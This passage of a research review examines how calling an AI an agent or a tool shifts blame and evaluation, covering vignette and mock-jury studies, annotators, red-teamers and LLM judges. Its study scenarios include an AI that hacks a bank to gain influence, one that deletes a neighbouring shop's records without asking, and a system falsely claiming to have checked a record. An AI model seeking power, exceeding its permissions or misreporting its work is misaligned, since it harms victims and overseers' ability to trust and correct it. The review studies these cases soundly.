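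Neither shift was large across all the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. Managers kept about 59 of the 100 points for themselves when an AI tool had helped them write the drafts, 58 when ALEX-3 had written the drafts and 56 when Alex had. The team's share rose much more, from 21 points with the tool to 33 with Alex, presumably because managers counted Alex as part of the team.

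## Bank-hacking vignettes and mock juries: who chose the means and who can be blamed

Managers in Wiles and colleagues' study gave an AI system about 3 points more of the accountability, out of 100, when it was called an employee instead of a tool. Blame can shift much more when a story changes what the system did. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments on a fictional bank theft, people blamed an AI system about 26 points more, on a scale up to 100, when the system thought of robbing the bank than when its user did.

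In every version of the main experiment, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. In the first version, he orders the break-in. In the second, he asks the system only to "generate money quickly". In the third, he mentions his plans and his need for funds but doesn't ask the system to do anything. The system infers that money would increase its own influence and starts hacking.

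Just over 50 people read each version. They rated the AI system and Brown on separate scales, so they could blame both fully or neither.

| Version | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Causal role: AI | Causal role: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| AI chooses the means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

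### The jump and the plateau

A reasonable explanation for the jump between the top two rows is that Brown knowingly sets a crime in motion when he orders the hacking, whereas only the system chooses a crime when he asks just for money. In an earlier study, Carro and Lagnado gave 50 people a version in which the AI chose the means and asked them to explain their ratings. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intentions or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm. This fits the path model of blame, in which intention is one of the main questions.

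The AI system broke into the bank in every version, and people usually see whoever acts last as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment with two humans in which participants generally saw the person who carried out a harmful instruction as the cause, not the person who gave it. When an AI system carried out the instruction, participants picked the person who gave it. They may have thought that an AI system under orders, unlike a person who can refuse, is a mechanism that passes on its user's decision. Participants also thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without Brown and without the AI, so they were not simply blaming whoever the theft depended on.

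Readers also rated the system's ability to foresee the outcome higher when it chose to hack (69) than when it followed Brown's order (52), although the hacking was the same. A reader who learns that a system made a choice may also infer that it understood the consequences, but few incident reports contain direct evidence of whether it did.

Letting the system choose the goal as well made no detectable difference. Perhaps the choice to rob a bank had already convinced readers that the system acted intentionally, so a motive such as gaining influence added little. Or readers may not have taken software's motives seriously. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect, since the data are consistent with the AI's blame rising or falling by up to about 11 points.

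The plateau is harder to explain in Brown's case. He received as much blame for mentioning his plans as for asking the system to make money fast. But the story says that his conversation set off the system's power-seeking behaviour, which gave readers a reason to fault him. Readers also disagreed widely, with an average rating of 49 and a standard deviation of 35.

Blame for Brown fell by about 37 points when the AI chose the means, more than blame for the AI rose. People could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less, so the drop reflects a new judgement of what he had done.

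### The same act by a person and by an AI system

Carro and Lagnado next swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank. One group read a version in which the system told him to break into the accounts. Another read that it told him only to make money quickly, and he decided on the theft himself. Together with the original results, these show how much blame a person and an AI system received for doing the same thing.

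| What the party did | Blame for a person | Blame for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

In every row, people blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI system. Autonomy therefore raises the blame on an AI system, but not to the level of a person who made the same choice. Some readers presumably doubt that anyone can blame software in the full sense.

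When one party ordered the theft and the other carried it out, readers rated the human's blame at about 87 in either role. When the instruction was innocent, they gave most of the blame to whichever party had decided on the crime, whether human or AI. Whether a party is human or AI therefore matters most when both took part in the wrongdoing.

These comparisons are less reliable than those within the main experiment because Carro and Lagnado recruited the readers of the swapped stories separately, and those readers were about seven years older on average than the original ones. The swapped stories are also odd, since the AI system wants the money to launch its own political campaign. These differences probably don't fully explain gaps of 20 to 40 points, but they make the exact sizes uncertain.

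### More parties to blame

Real incidents usually involve a developer, so Carro and Lagnado added one to their stories. In the story where Brown orders the theft, the developer had found in testing that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story where the AI chooses the means, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown left the system running while he went grocery shopping.

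Readers blamed the developer heavily in both cases (78 and 82). This counts against a strong version of the "responsibility gap", the idea that people may escape responsibility for what sufficiently autonomous systems do. When the AI chose the means, readers blamed the developer (82) more than the AI (68), even though the AI had committed the theft.

Another experiment divided the AI system into two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" took the credentials and transferred the money. When Brown ordered the hacking, readers blamed the two parts about equally (48 and 50). When he did not, they blamed the agentic tool more than the language model (79 against 70), even though it had "tool" in its name. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.039).

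The list of parties seems to affect the user as well. The table shows the four versions in which the AI chose the means.

| Version | Readers | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI only | 50 | 45 | 78 |
| With the political campaign | 56 | 50 | 74 |
| With a developer | 78 | 36 | 68 |
| AI split into two parts | 80 | 28 | 70 and 79 |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowers the user's blame but not the AI's. They base this on a comparison with the version that includes the political campaign, which the developer version leaves out. The earlier study with 50 readers also leaves out the campaign, so it is a better comparison. Compared with that study, the user's blame falls by about 9 points and the AI's by about 10, and only the AI's fall is statistically significant, though barely (p of about 0.04). The results therefore do not show that adding a developer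 lowers the user's blame in particular.

The effect of splitting the AI is better supported. Blame for Brown falls by about 17 points against the same baseline (p below 0.01), even though readers again used separate scales. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts of the system and leave less for the human. They also report that the AI's score as a cause fell from 79.5 to 68.7 after the split. But 68.7 is the language model's score alone. The two parts average 73.5, so the fall is smaller than reported.

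Splitting the AI system into two components changed both the story and the answer form. Readers learned more about what happened inside the machine, which may have made Brown's request seem further from the theft, and they had two AI parties to rate instead of one. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the detailed story and varying only whether the form lists one AI system or two components.

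### A driving assistant that people called a tool

The AI systems in the bank stories do a great deal on their own, but the one in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) can only warn. The study's 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car with the right of way approaches. An AI assistant, if switched on, alerts the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Some participants read that the driver crashed, and others that the driver avoided the crash.

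Participants rated their agreement that each party was responsible, from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). After a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher when it was on than when it was off, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the driver avoided the crash, switching the assistant on raised its rating by 137 points and lowered the driver's by 43.

Participants nevertheless described the assistant as a tool, whether it was on or off. They assigned it as much responsibility when it communicated through the vibrating wheel as when it used the voice, so it did not need to communicate like a human to be held responsible. Asking reviewers whether they regard a system as a tool may therefore reveal little about whether they will hold it responsible for a failure.

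The differences that Longin and colleagues report imply that the active assistant's average responsibility rating after a crash was at most about 4, close to the midpoint of the scale. Readers had moved from clearly denying that the assistant was responsible to, at best, neither agreeing nor disagreeing. They were much readier to credit it when a crash was avoided. Research on human advisers shows a similar tendency to give them more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

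Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Switching that device on did not make people hold it more responsible. The researchers also report no significant change for the driver, but the driver's average responsibility rating was 17 points lower when the device was on, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points. An ordinary device may also relieve the driver of some responsibility. The evidence is stronger that people held only the AI assistant more responsible when it was on, although it comes from comparing two separately recruited groups rather than randomly assigned ones.

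Readers could also reasonably think it matters that the device is powered by AI, since that is a fact about how it works. An AI assistant might have to interpret a scene, which gives it more ways to be wrong than a simpler device that might only react to a sensor.

### Robots, machines and an AI with a dog

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, came closer to changing only a name. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents that injured someone, set in places such as factories and hospitals. In one, a metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. The rod is being moved along the production line by "an autonomous fabrication robot" in one version and "a fabrication machine" in the other, and the rest of the account is the same.

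Each of 145 participants read eight accounts of accidents, four about robots and four about machines. On a seven-point scale, they blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). The difference was 0.35 points in a second experiment with 143 people. Because each participant judged several accidents under both labels, the experiments could detect these small effects with fairly small samples. But participants could notice the two labels, which may have made them more prominent than they would be in a single report.

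The label did not reduce the blame on people. In the first experiment, participants also rated a manager who was directly responsible for employees' health and safety. The manager's blame differed by only 0.03 points between the labels, and the confidence interval (−0.08 to 0.15) makes a meaningful fall unlikely. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can blame a machine more without blaming anyone else less.

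Dawtry and Callan attribute the effect to perceived agency, which they measured with questions about abilities such as self-control. Participants rated the robots slightly higher in agency than the machines but gave both the same near-zero ratings for feelings. Those who saw more agency assigned more blame. Perceived agency therefore seems to raise blame even when people think a machine feels nothing.

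The blame score mixes judgements of blame and causation. It averages ratings of moral responsibility, blameworthiness and whether the robot or machine "caused this accident to happen". As with Friedman and Millett's students, some of the higher blame for robots could reflect only a belief that the machine helped cause the harm.

In a final experiment, Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about one of two versions of an armed military robot. One version had more sophisticated sensors and target tracking, and more independence from human oversight, than the other. In both, the robot fired during a raid under unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl died. Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more (3.53 against 2.95), but blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator about the same either way. They blamed both humans far more than the robot.

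Mind perception also plays a part in Joo's studies, where people held an AI system more responsible when a story made it humanlike. One experiment used two stories, one about distributing Covid vaccines and the other about censoring important news. In the humanlike version of the vaccine story, the AI is Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, hikes and has a dog. "Tay determined the order" in which medical workers were vaccinated. In the plain version, a university developed an AI, and people used "the AI-powered program" to determine the order.

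The humanlike version raised ratings of Tay's mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale and raised the fault people assigned to Tay by an estimated 0.66 points. It did not change how much they liked, trusted or feared Tay, so the extra fault does not seem to come from a general dislike.

The sentence about who determined the order is close to the contrast between agent and tool descriptions. However, readers also learned Tay's age, height, hobbies and favourite film, so the experiment cannot show how much the verb contributed. An auditor would not include such personal details in a report on a hospital's software. Because of a technical fault, participants also read varying numbers of stories, leaving 216 judgements from 163 people, and the result (p = 0.02) needs a larger replication.

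In Joo's survey of cases based on real incidents, participants again had to divide 100% of the responsibility, here among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about 4 percentage points more for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The programmer's and government's shares showed no reliable change. This is only a correlation, and because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce the combined share of the others.

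### Mock jurors who had to stop blaming the AI

In American law, an AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot find it at fault or make it pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would like to assign to it. They taught 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, how to judge legal fault. Fault required a lack of reasonable care, harm that would not have happened without that lack of care, and a kind of harm that people could reasonably foresee. Each person then acted as a mock juror in two of four cases of accidental harm and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it.

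Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) put at least some fault on the AI in at least one case. How often they did so depended on what the system had done. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system frees up space by deleting a neighbouring shop's records without asking anyone. About 37% of verdicts in that case gave the AI some fault. In the other, a man with a kidney condition ignores the system's advice to see a doctor and follows a friend's suggestion to fast. There, 10% of verdicts gave the AI some fault.

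Some jurors applied the legal tests to the software as if it were a person. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. These jurors all thought the system had done something wrong, but they disagreed about how independent it was.

The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the remaining three parties. In a case about a leaked novel, an author emails an unpublished manuscript to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains its system on the upload, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal.

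One juror at first gave the author 10%, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. If the company should answer for its system, the 15 points go to the company. If the juror simply ignores the AI and keeps the other parties in proportion, each share grows by the same factor:

new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

The author's 10% then becomes 100 × 10 ÷ 85, or about 11.8%. The juror did neither of these things.

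| Party | First division | AI's share goes to the company | Shares scaled up | Juror's second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author (victim) | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 25 |
| Company (deployer) | 40 | 55 | 47.1 | 30 |
| Editor (user) | 35 | 35 | 41.2 | 45 |
| AI system | 15 | – | – | – |

The author and the editor together gained 25 points, more than the AI's earlier share, because the company's share also fell. Even compared with scaling up, they gained about 17 points. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the author would recover $75,000 instead of the $90,000 under the first division.

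Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", meaning that fault first assigned to the AI ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Jurors had blamed the AI and passed the comprehension check in 97 verdicts. Fault leaked in 71 of these (73%) by the standard that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. It leaked in 26 of 95 (27%) by the scaling-up standard, excluding two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI. These are percentages of verdicts, and some jurors contributed two.

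The 27% is the better measure of whether people changed their minds about the humans. A second juror who began with the same division as in the table moved to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor, which is the scaled-up division rounded to whole numbers. Under the stricter standard, this is still leakage. That standard suits someone who believes deployers should answer for their systems, but a juror can reject that belief without being confused or unfair.

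Even the 27% may include changes unrelated to the AI's removal. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may just have had second thoughts about the case. They probably hadn't forgotten their earlier answers, because the survey reminded them. The fixed total also forced jurors to give the AI's points to someone.

In the last part of the study, jurors divided the fault again after learning how their percentages would affect compensation. Some learned a rule with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with 50% of the fault receives nothing. Jurors rarely used this knowledge to change the outcome. Among those who learned a threshold rule, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those whose rules had no threshold. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving essentially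 the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the full compensation owed from either of them. If fault shifts to a user who has no money, the victim could still collect from the deployer. The proposal would not help when fault shifts to the victim, because that reduces the compensation itself. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, fault shifted only to the victim.

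### The moral crumple zone

The movement of fault towards users resembles an older idea. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and described how people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

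The two ideas measure blame against different standards. Elish's crumple zone implies that the human did not deserve the blame, while Nguyen and colleagues compare each juror's second answer with the first. The editor who uploaded someone else's manuscript had real control and could have written the feedback without AI, so assigning the editor a larger share of the blame is not obviously a mistake. The author is the victim rather than an operator, and the crumple zone does not describe fault that moves to a victim.

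The bank-hacking results suggest when a user risks becoming a crumple zone. When the form listed the AI and the story said the AI chose the crime, readers rated the user 50 or less. If a form lists only people and companies, a reader who mainly faults the system must either omit that judgement or blame someone else. This could affect audits, because a finding normally names a person or organisation that must fix the problem.

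### Changed facts and changed words

The table shows how much the responsibility or blame assigned to the AI or machine rose, as a percentage of the scale's full range. This gives a rough idea of how much each kind of change matters.

| What changed | Experiment | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | Dawtry and Callan | 5–6% |
| A more capable military robot | Dawtry and Callan | 10% |
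| A name, a life story and agent grammar | Joo | 11% |
| Driving assistant on instead of off, after a crash | Longin and colleagues | 24% |
| AI chose the means instead of the user | Carro and Lagnado | 26% |

Changing what the system did had the largest effects, and changing its label had the smallest. But the stories, questions and participants all differ, so this order is only suggestive. The table does not show that wording accounts for 5% and facts for the rest, because the stories that changed the facts also changed the words.

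Carro and Lagnado call Brown "malicious" only in the story where he orders the hacking. In the story where the AI chooses the means, it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which is how one would describe an agent. The extra 26 points could come partly from those phrases. The plateau is weak evidence against a large contribution from wording, because the last story adds more mental language, about inferring and valuing influence, but blame does not rise. However, the facts also changed in that story, so the effects of the wording and the facts could have offset each other.

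A direct test would remove the language of agency but still have the system choose the means. One version could say that the AI decided to hack the bank. Another could say that the program's output included a plan to break into accounts, although the user's request had not mentioned doing so. Both would tell readers that the crime was not in the instructions.

Dawtry and Callan's label experiments come closest to this. They show that changing two or three words can change blame for an identical accident, but they cannot show that the words matter apart from the information they carry. Readers learn from "autonomous" that the machine controls its own movements, which bears on how the accident might have happened. Dawtry and Callan could settle this by telling every reader how much the device does without human control, then calling it a robot for half of them and a machine for the rest.

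## Annotators and red-teamers

Members of the public judged the robot accidents and the bank theft. We don't know whether wording affects annotators, red-teamers and auditors in the same way, because nobody appears to have randomly assigned them an agent or a tool description of the same model. Wiles and colleagues came closest, but their participants were managers reviewing ordinary business documents. The evidence on annotators and red-teamers is therefore indirect. It concerns their attitudes, their expectations and the questions they answer, any of which a description might influence.

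### Annotators who like AI

Many annotators now accept or correct labels suggested by an AI system instead of labeling data from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave this kind of task to 2,784 people on a crowdworking site. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a suggested figure such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors.

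They measured two kinds of mistake:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

Undercorrection is the reverse of recall, so an annotator who accepts 30% of the wrong suggestions has a recall of 70%.

About a week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI accepted more of its errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The link between liking AI and missing its errors remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

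The sceptics' higher accuracy may depend partly on how common errors were. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion, so rejecting a suggestion was right more often than not. Suppose one annotator rejects 70% of wrong figures and 20% of correct ones, while a more suspicious annotator rejects 80% and 30%. On the seven tables, the suspicious annotator would be slightly more accurate (76% against 74%). If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the suspicious annotator would be less accurate (71% against 79%). Sceptics are still preferable when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

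Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better checkers. The 1,554 annotators who never took the survey also performed like those who liked AI. If attitude explained the differences, a group with mixed attitudes should have performed somewhere in the middle. These annotators may have liked AI more than the survey group, which the researchers had chosen to represent American adults, or the two groups may have differed in some other way.

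A description can affect annotators through their attitudes only if it changes those attitudes. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, several pages of anthropomorphic language did not noticeably change general opinions of AI. Beck and colleagues tried to change what annotators thought of the system during the task by making its first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people checked the other seven, although annotators who missed the early errors had no reason to change their opinion. A single label such as "agent" or "tool" might have even less effect.

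Annotators rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took more work because they had to supply the right figure. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also made fewer false corrections, so their accuracy did not clearly suffer. Red-teamers usually have to write up each failure, which could likewise reduce the number they report, whatever they think of the system.

Detection also depended on the type of error, with annotators catching 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but just 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules to catch. An experiment on wording would need moderately difficult errors, because how the system is described can't change the detection rate much when nearly everyone, or nearly no one, finds the error.

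### Mistakes a person would not make

A rater's idea of how a system works may affect how serious its errors seem. A rater who thinks a camera system sees as people do might forgive it for missing a half-hidden person, but not one in plain sight. A rater who thinks of it as a statistical filter has less reason to expect its mistakes to resemble a person's.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared these two kinds of miss in three experiments, each with 33 non-experts. In the first, participants looked at 48 sequences of railway images in which red ellipses, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people an AI system had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance on a scale up to 100. On average, they gave it 95 when it had marked everyone, 66 when it had missed people who were hard to see and 54 when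 it had missed people who were easy to see.

The assumption that a machine perceives as people do, which psychologists call cognitive anthropomorphism, would explain the 12-point gap between the two kinds of miss. The caption on the marked image, "This is what the AI has attended to", may have encouraged this assumption, but its effect is unknown because every participant saw it.

Differences in danger could also explain the gap, because people who are hard to see are often further from the train, which then has more time to brake. Müller's averages for each position suggest that these differences explain at least part of it.

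| Position of the missed person | Rating when hard to see | Rating when easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 metres away | 36 | 45 |
| In the train's path, further away | 57–62 | 46 |
| Outside its path, under 40 metres away | 69 | 64 |
| Outside its path, further away | 77–82 | 67 |

When the missed person was close to the train and in its path, participants rated the AI even lower for missing someone hard to see than for missing someone obvious. The two ratings were for different images and Müller did not test the difference between them, so this comparison is only rough. Participants' written explanations also give little sign that they were thinking about the system's mind. About 14% mentioned whether someone was on the tracks, while fewer than 2% mentioned what the AI should have been able to infer. Müller concludes that the causes of the gap are "far from clear",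 so the experiments are only weak evidence that how severely raters judge a failure depends on the kind of mind or mechanism they imagine.

These results are better evidence that raters apply their own standards. Participants had learned from a video that the AI could not assess risk and that its only task was to detect people, yet they still marked it down heavily for missing someone in danger. They were asked how well the AI had done its job. The danger would be relevant to a severity rating, since missing a person in front of a train is worse than missing one on a distant platform. An accurate account of what a system does, which a good tool description would include, may therefore not stop raters from judging it on a wider task. Müller had no comparison group without the video, so the video may have helped somewhat.

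### Bright rats and friendly pigs

A description can also affect evaluators by telling them what to expect. Psychologists call this an expectancy effect, and the classic demonstration is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963. They gave 12 students ordinary rats to train in a maze. They told six students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would probably do badly. Scientific American (1968) reported that the "bright" rats did better from the start, while some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. The students with "bright" rats also found them more pleasant and likeable.

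*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which students trained rats to press a lever. In all five classes, the rats with the better reputation did better, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the classes' results (p = 0.02).

The students may have recorded the same behaviour more generously, or they may have handled the "bright" rats more gently and so trained them better. Born therefore turns to an experiment in which the animals could not react. Researchers asked 157 veterinary students to score how pigs behaved towards one another in two videos, one of which supposedly showed pigs bred to be sociable. The videos were the same recording, with one copy flipped and its brightness slightly changed. When students believed the pigs were the sociable ones, they recorded more friendly and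 less hostile behaviour. The effect was about 0.62 of a standard deviation, roughly twice the effect of the agent description on the AI's responsibility in the portrait story.

But false information does not always bias scores. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, raters scored clips of fish reflexes twice, once with the true time the fish had spent out of water and once with a false time. Raters who expected more time out of water to weaken the reflexes did not give lower scores when the time shown was falsely long.

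The comparison with AI evaluation is limited because "bright" and "sociable" imply a particular result, while "agent" and "tool" do not. An annotator could expect an agent to be more capable than a tool, or to make careless mistakes like a person. The pig experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of telling annotators that a model is the company's safest yet than about the effect of calling it an agent.

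The other limit is that a saved output cannot react to the person reading it. Annotators who score saved outputs are like the students with the pig videos, since their expectations can change only the scores. Red-teamers are more like the students with the rats, because a chatbot's next reply depends on how they treat it.

### Questions and hidden labels

Evaluators read the question on the form as well as the description of the system, and Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don’t You Agree?*, warned that the question's wording could bias human ratings of computer-generated text. Asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" implies that A is better, whereas asking how the two compare does not. They also worried that instructions could reveal which system the researchers had built. They cited an earlier experiment in which participants who knew which of two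 systems the interviewer had developed tended to prefer that system, even when it was worse.

The paper was an opinion piece with invented examples, so it did not measure how far a leading question would shift ratings of text. It did report that only eight of 51 published studies with human evaluation gave the exact questions they asked. Readers of the other 43 could not check whether the questions called the system an assistant, a model or something else.

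Müller's experiments show that the form of a question can greatly affect ratings. The same people rated the AI once for each image and once for the whole sequence. When the AI had missed people in plain sight, the ratings of single images averaged 69, but the rating of the whole sequence was 54. That 15-point gap is larger than the effect of whether the missed people were easy or hard to see.

Researchers have since given much of this work to language models. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers and found that in 2025 more papers used automated judges than human evaluation. According to *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026), these judges too are sensitive to how a question is framed.

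Some researchers who still use human annotators take more care than the early studies did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), annotators scored AI systems' explanations of how parts of a neural network work, using written instructions, definitions and examples for each score. The researchers shuffled the explanations and hid which model had written each one, but the annotators saw them under names such as "Agent A" and "Agent B".

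This protects the comparison between models, because any effect of the word "agent" should apply to all of them. But if the word makes annotators stricter or more lenient, every model's score will be too low or too high, and nobody could tell without a second group of annotators who saw "System A" and "System B" instead.

### Outputs that sound like an agent

Even a neutral label may have little effect if the output itself suggests an agent. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry, I misread your question" is describing itself as an agent, and annotators have to read that description to do their job.

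*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such replies change how people see a system. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave in either a very humanlike or a much less humanlike way. The humanlike behaviours included using "I", claiming to have feelings or a body, and building a relationship with the user. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to chat with one version for 10 to 20 minutes.

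People who used the more humanlike version rated its humanness at 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the other group. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who used the more humanlike version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time.

Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues scored these paragraphs with a program that hides each mention of the chatbot and estimates whether a human pronoun, such as "she", would fit the gap better than "it". For the median paragraph, a human pronoun was about four times as likely as "it" in the humanlike group and three times as likely in the other group. So the chatbot's manner apparently influenced the words people used to describe it, as well as their answers to a survey.

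The paragraphs are less reliable evidence than the survey. Ibrahim and colleagues report a significant difference, but if their test included all 1,101 people, its statistic implies that the humanlike group scored higher in only about 52% of random pairs. A gap that small would not be significant in a sample of this size. They may have left some paragraphs out of the test, in which case the gap would be larger.

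This study shows that evaluators can form an impression of an agent without reading any label. It does not show that a humanlike chatbot gets gentler or harsher scores, because nobody in the study looked for errors or rated them. Such impressions could also hide the effect of a label in an experiment. If every output is full of "I think" and "I understand", annotators who read a tool description may see the system much as those who read an agent description do.

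Editing the outputs would remove the cues but could also remove what the evaluator needs to judge. A claim to have feelings may itself be a failure, and "I checked the record" is false if the system checked nothing. Rewriting that as "the record was checked" would make the error harder to recognise.

Red-teamers may meet more of these cues than annotators who read single replies. Ibrahim and colleagues also simulated five-turn conversations with four models from 2024. For nine of the 14 behaviours they tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Once a model had behaved in a humanlike way, it was more likely to do so in its next reply.

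### Choosing what to attack

Annotators score the outputs they are given, but red-teamers choose what to try, so calling a system an agent or a tool could affect the results of red-teaming before there is anything to score. Red-teamers who read that a model is an agent with goals might try to persuade it, deceive it or tempt it into breaking a rule, while those who read that it is a tool might feed it damaged files, unusual inputs or conflicting settings. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the attacks people choose under the two descriptions.

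The number of failures that a team records depends on three things:

recorded failures = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes the team recognises

If a team uses several types of attack, its total is the sum of this product over each type. Suppose persuasion works 10% of the time and technical attacks work 5% of the time. A team that makes 80 persuasion attempts and 20 technical attacks will produce about 9 failures, while a team that does the reverse will produce about 6. The first team's report makes the model look 50% more vulnerable, although both teams tested the same model and scored every attempt correctly.

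A classroom experiment with pigeons shows how letting observers choose what to watch can distort a simple count. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, emailed students telling them that a flock of pigeons was either close to starving or overfed. The students all watched the same one-minute video, and each chose two birds and counted their pecks. In a random sample of 35 birds from the video, 34% never fed, compared with only 10% of the birds that students chose, so the students' counts greatly overstated how much the flock was eating.

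The note had no detectable effect on the counts, and 24 of the 81 students reported an expectation that contradicted it. But students who said they expected hungry birds counted about four more pecks a minute than those who said they expected full ones. Keaney and colleagues think expectations mainly influenced which birds students chose. However, students reported their expectations after watching, so some who happened to pick a fast-pecking bird may have decided only then that they had expected it to be hungry.

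Red-teamers also choose where to look, and those who expect a model to scheme may spend longer on conversations that seem to be heading that way. They could misremember or ignore the description they received, as many of the students did. Experimenters would therefore have to ask them what they think the system is before they begin, and record every attempt, including abandoned ones.

A second opinion can correct only part of this. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), red-teamers rated the success of their own attacks on a five-point scale. The researchers considered these ratings subjective, so they had three other people review each transcript in a random sample of 500 attacks on each of two models. Reviewers rated how successful the red-teamer had been at making the "AI assistant say something bad". This wording presents the model as a speaker. The ratings also measure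 the red-teamer's success rather than the harm in the reply, so they are not a clean measure of severity.

Independent reviewers can identify replies that a red-teamer scored too harshly or too leniently, but they cannot tell from the transcripts how the model would have responded to attacks that nobody tried. If the whole team reads the same description and it leads them all to try persuasion, the reviewers could agree on every score while the technical failures remain unfound.

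## Language models as judges of labelled text

The prompt for an LLM judge contains a task, a system's response and marking instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge marks a single response, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it marks a response against a reference answer.

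None of these formats needs a description of the system that produced the response, but many prompts include one. It can appear in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) or in the rubric (the marking criteria). *MCP-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models use other software, has a criterion about "the agent's effectiveness in employing tools". *From Text to Voice* (2026) has its judge assess whether "the AI agent is correct" and puts the output under the heading "AI Agent Response". File names and the speaker tags that mark who wrote each part of a conversation can also describe the system.

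Nobody appears to have published a test that changes only whether the judge's prompt calls the evaluated system an agent or a tool. The closest evidence comes from experiments with labels that name a text's author.

### One text, six filenames

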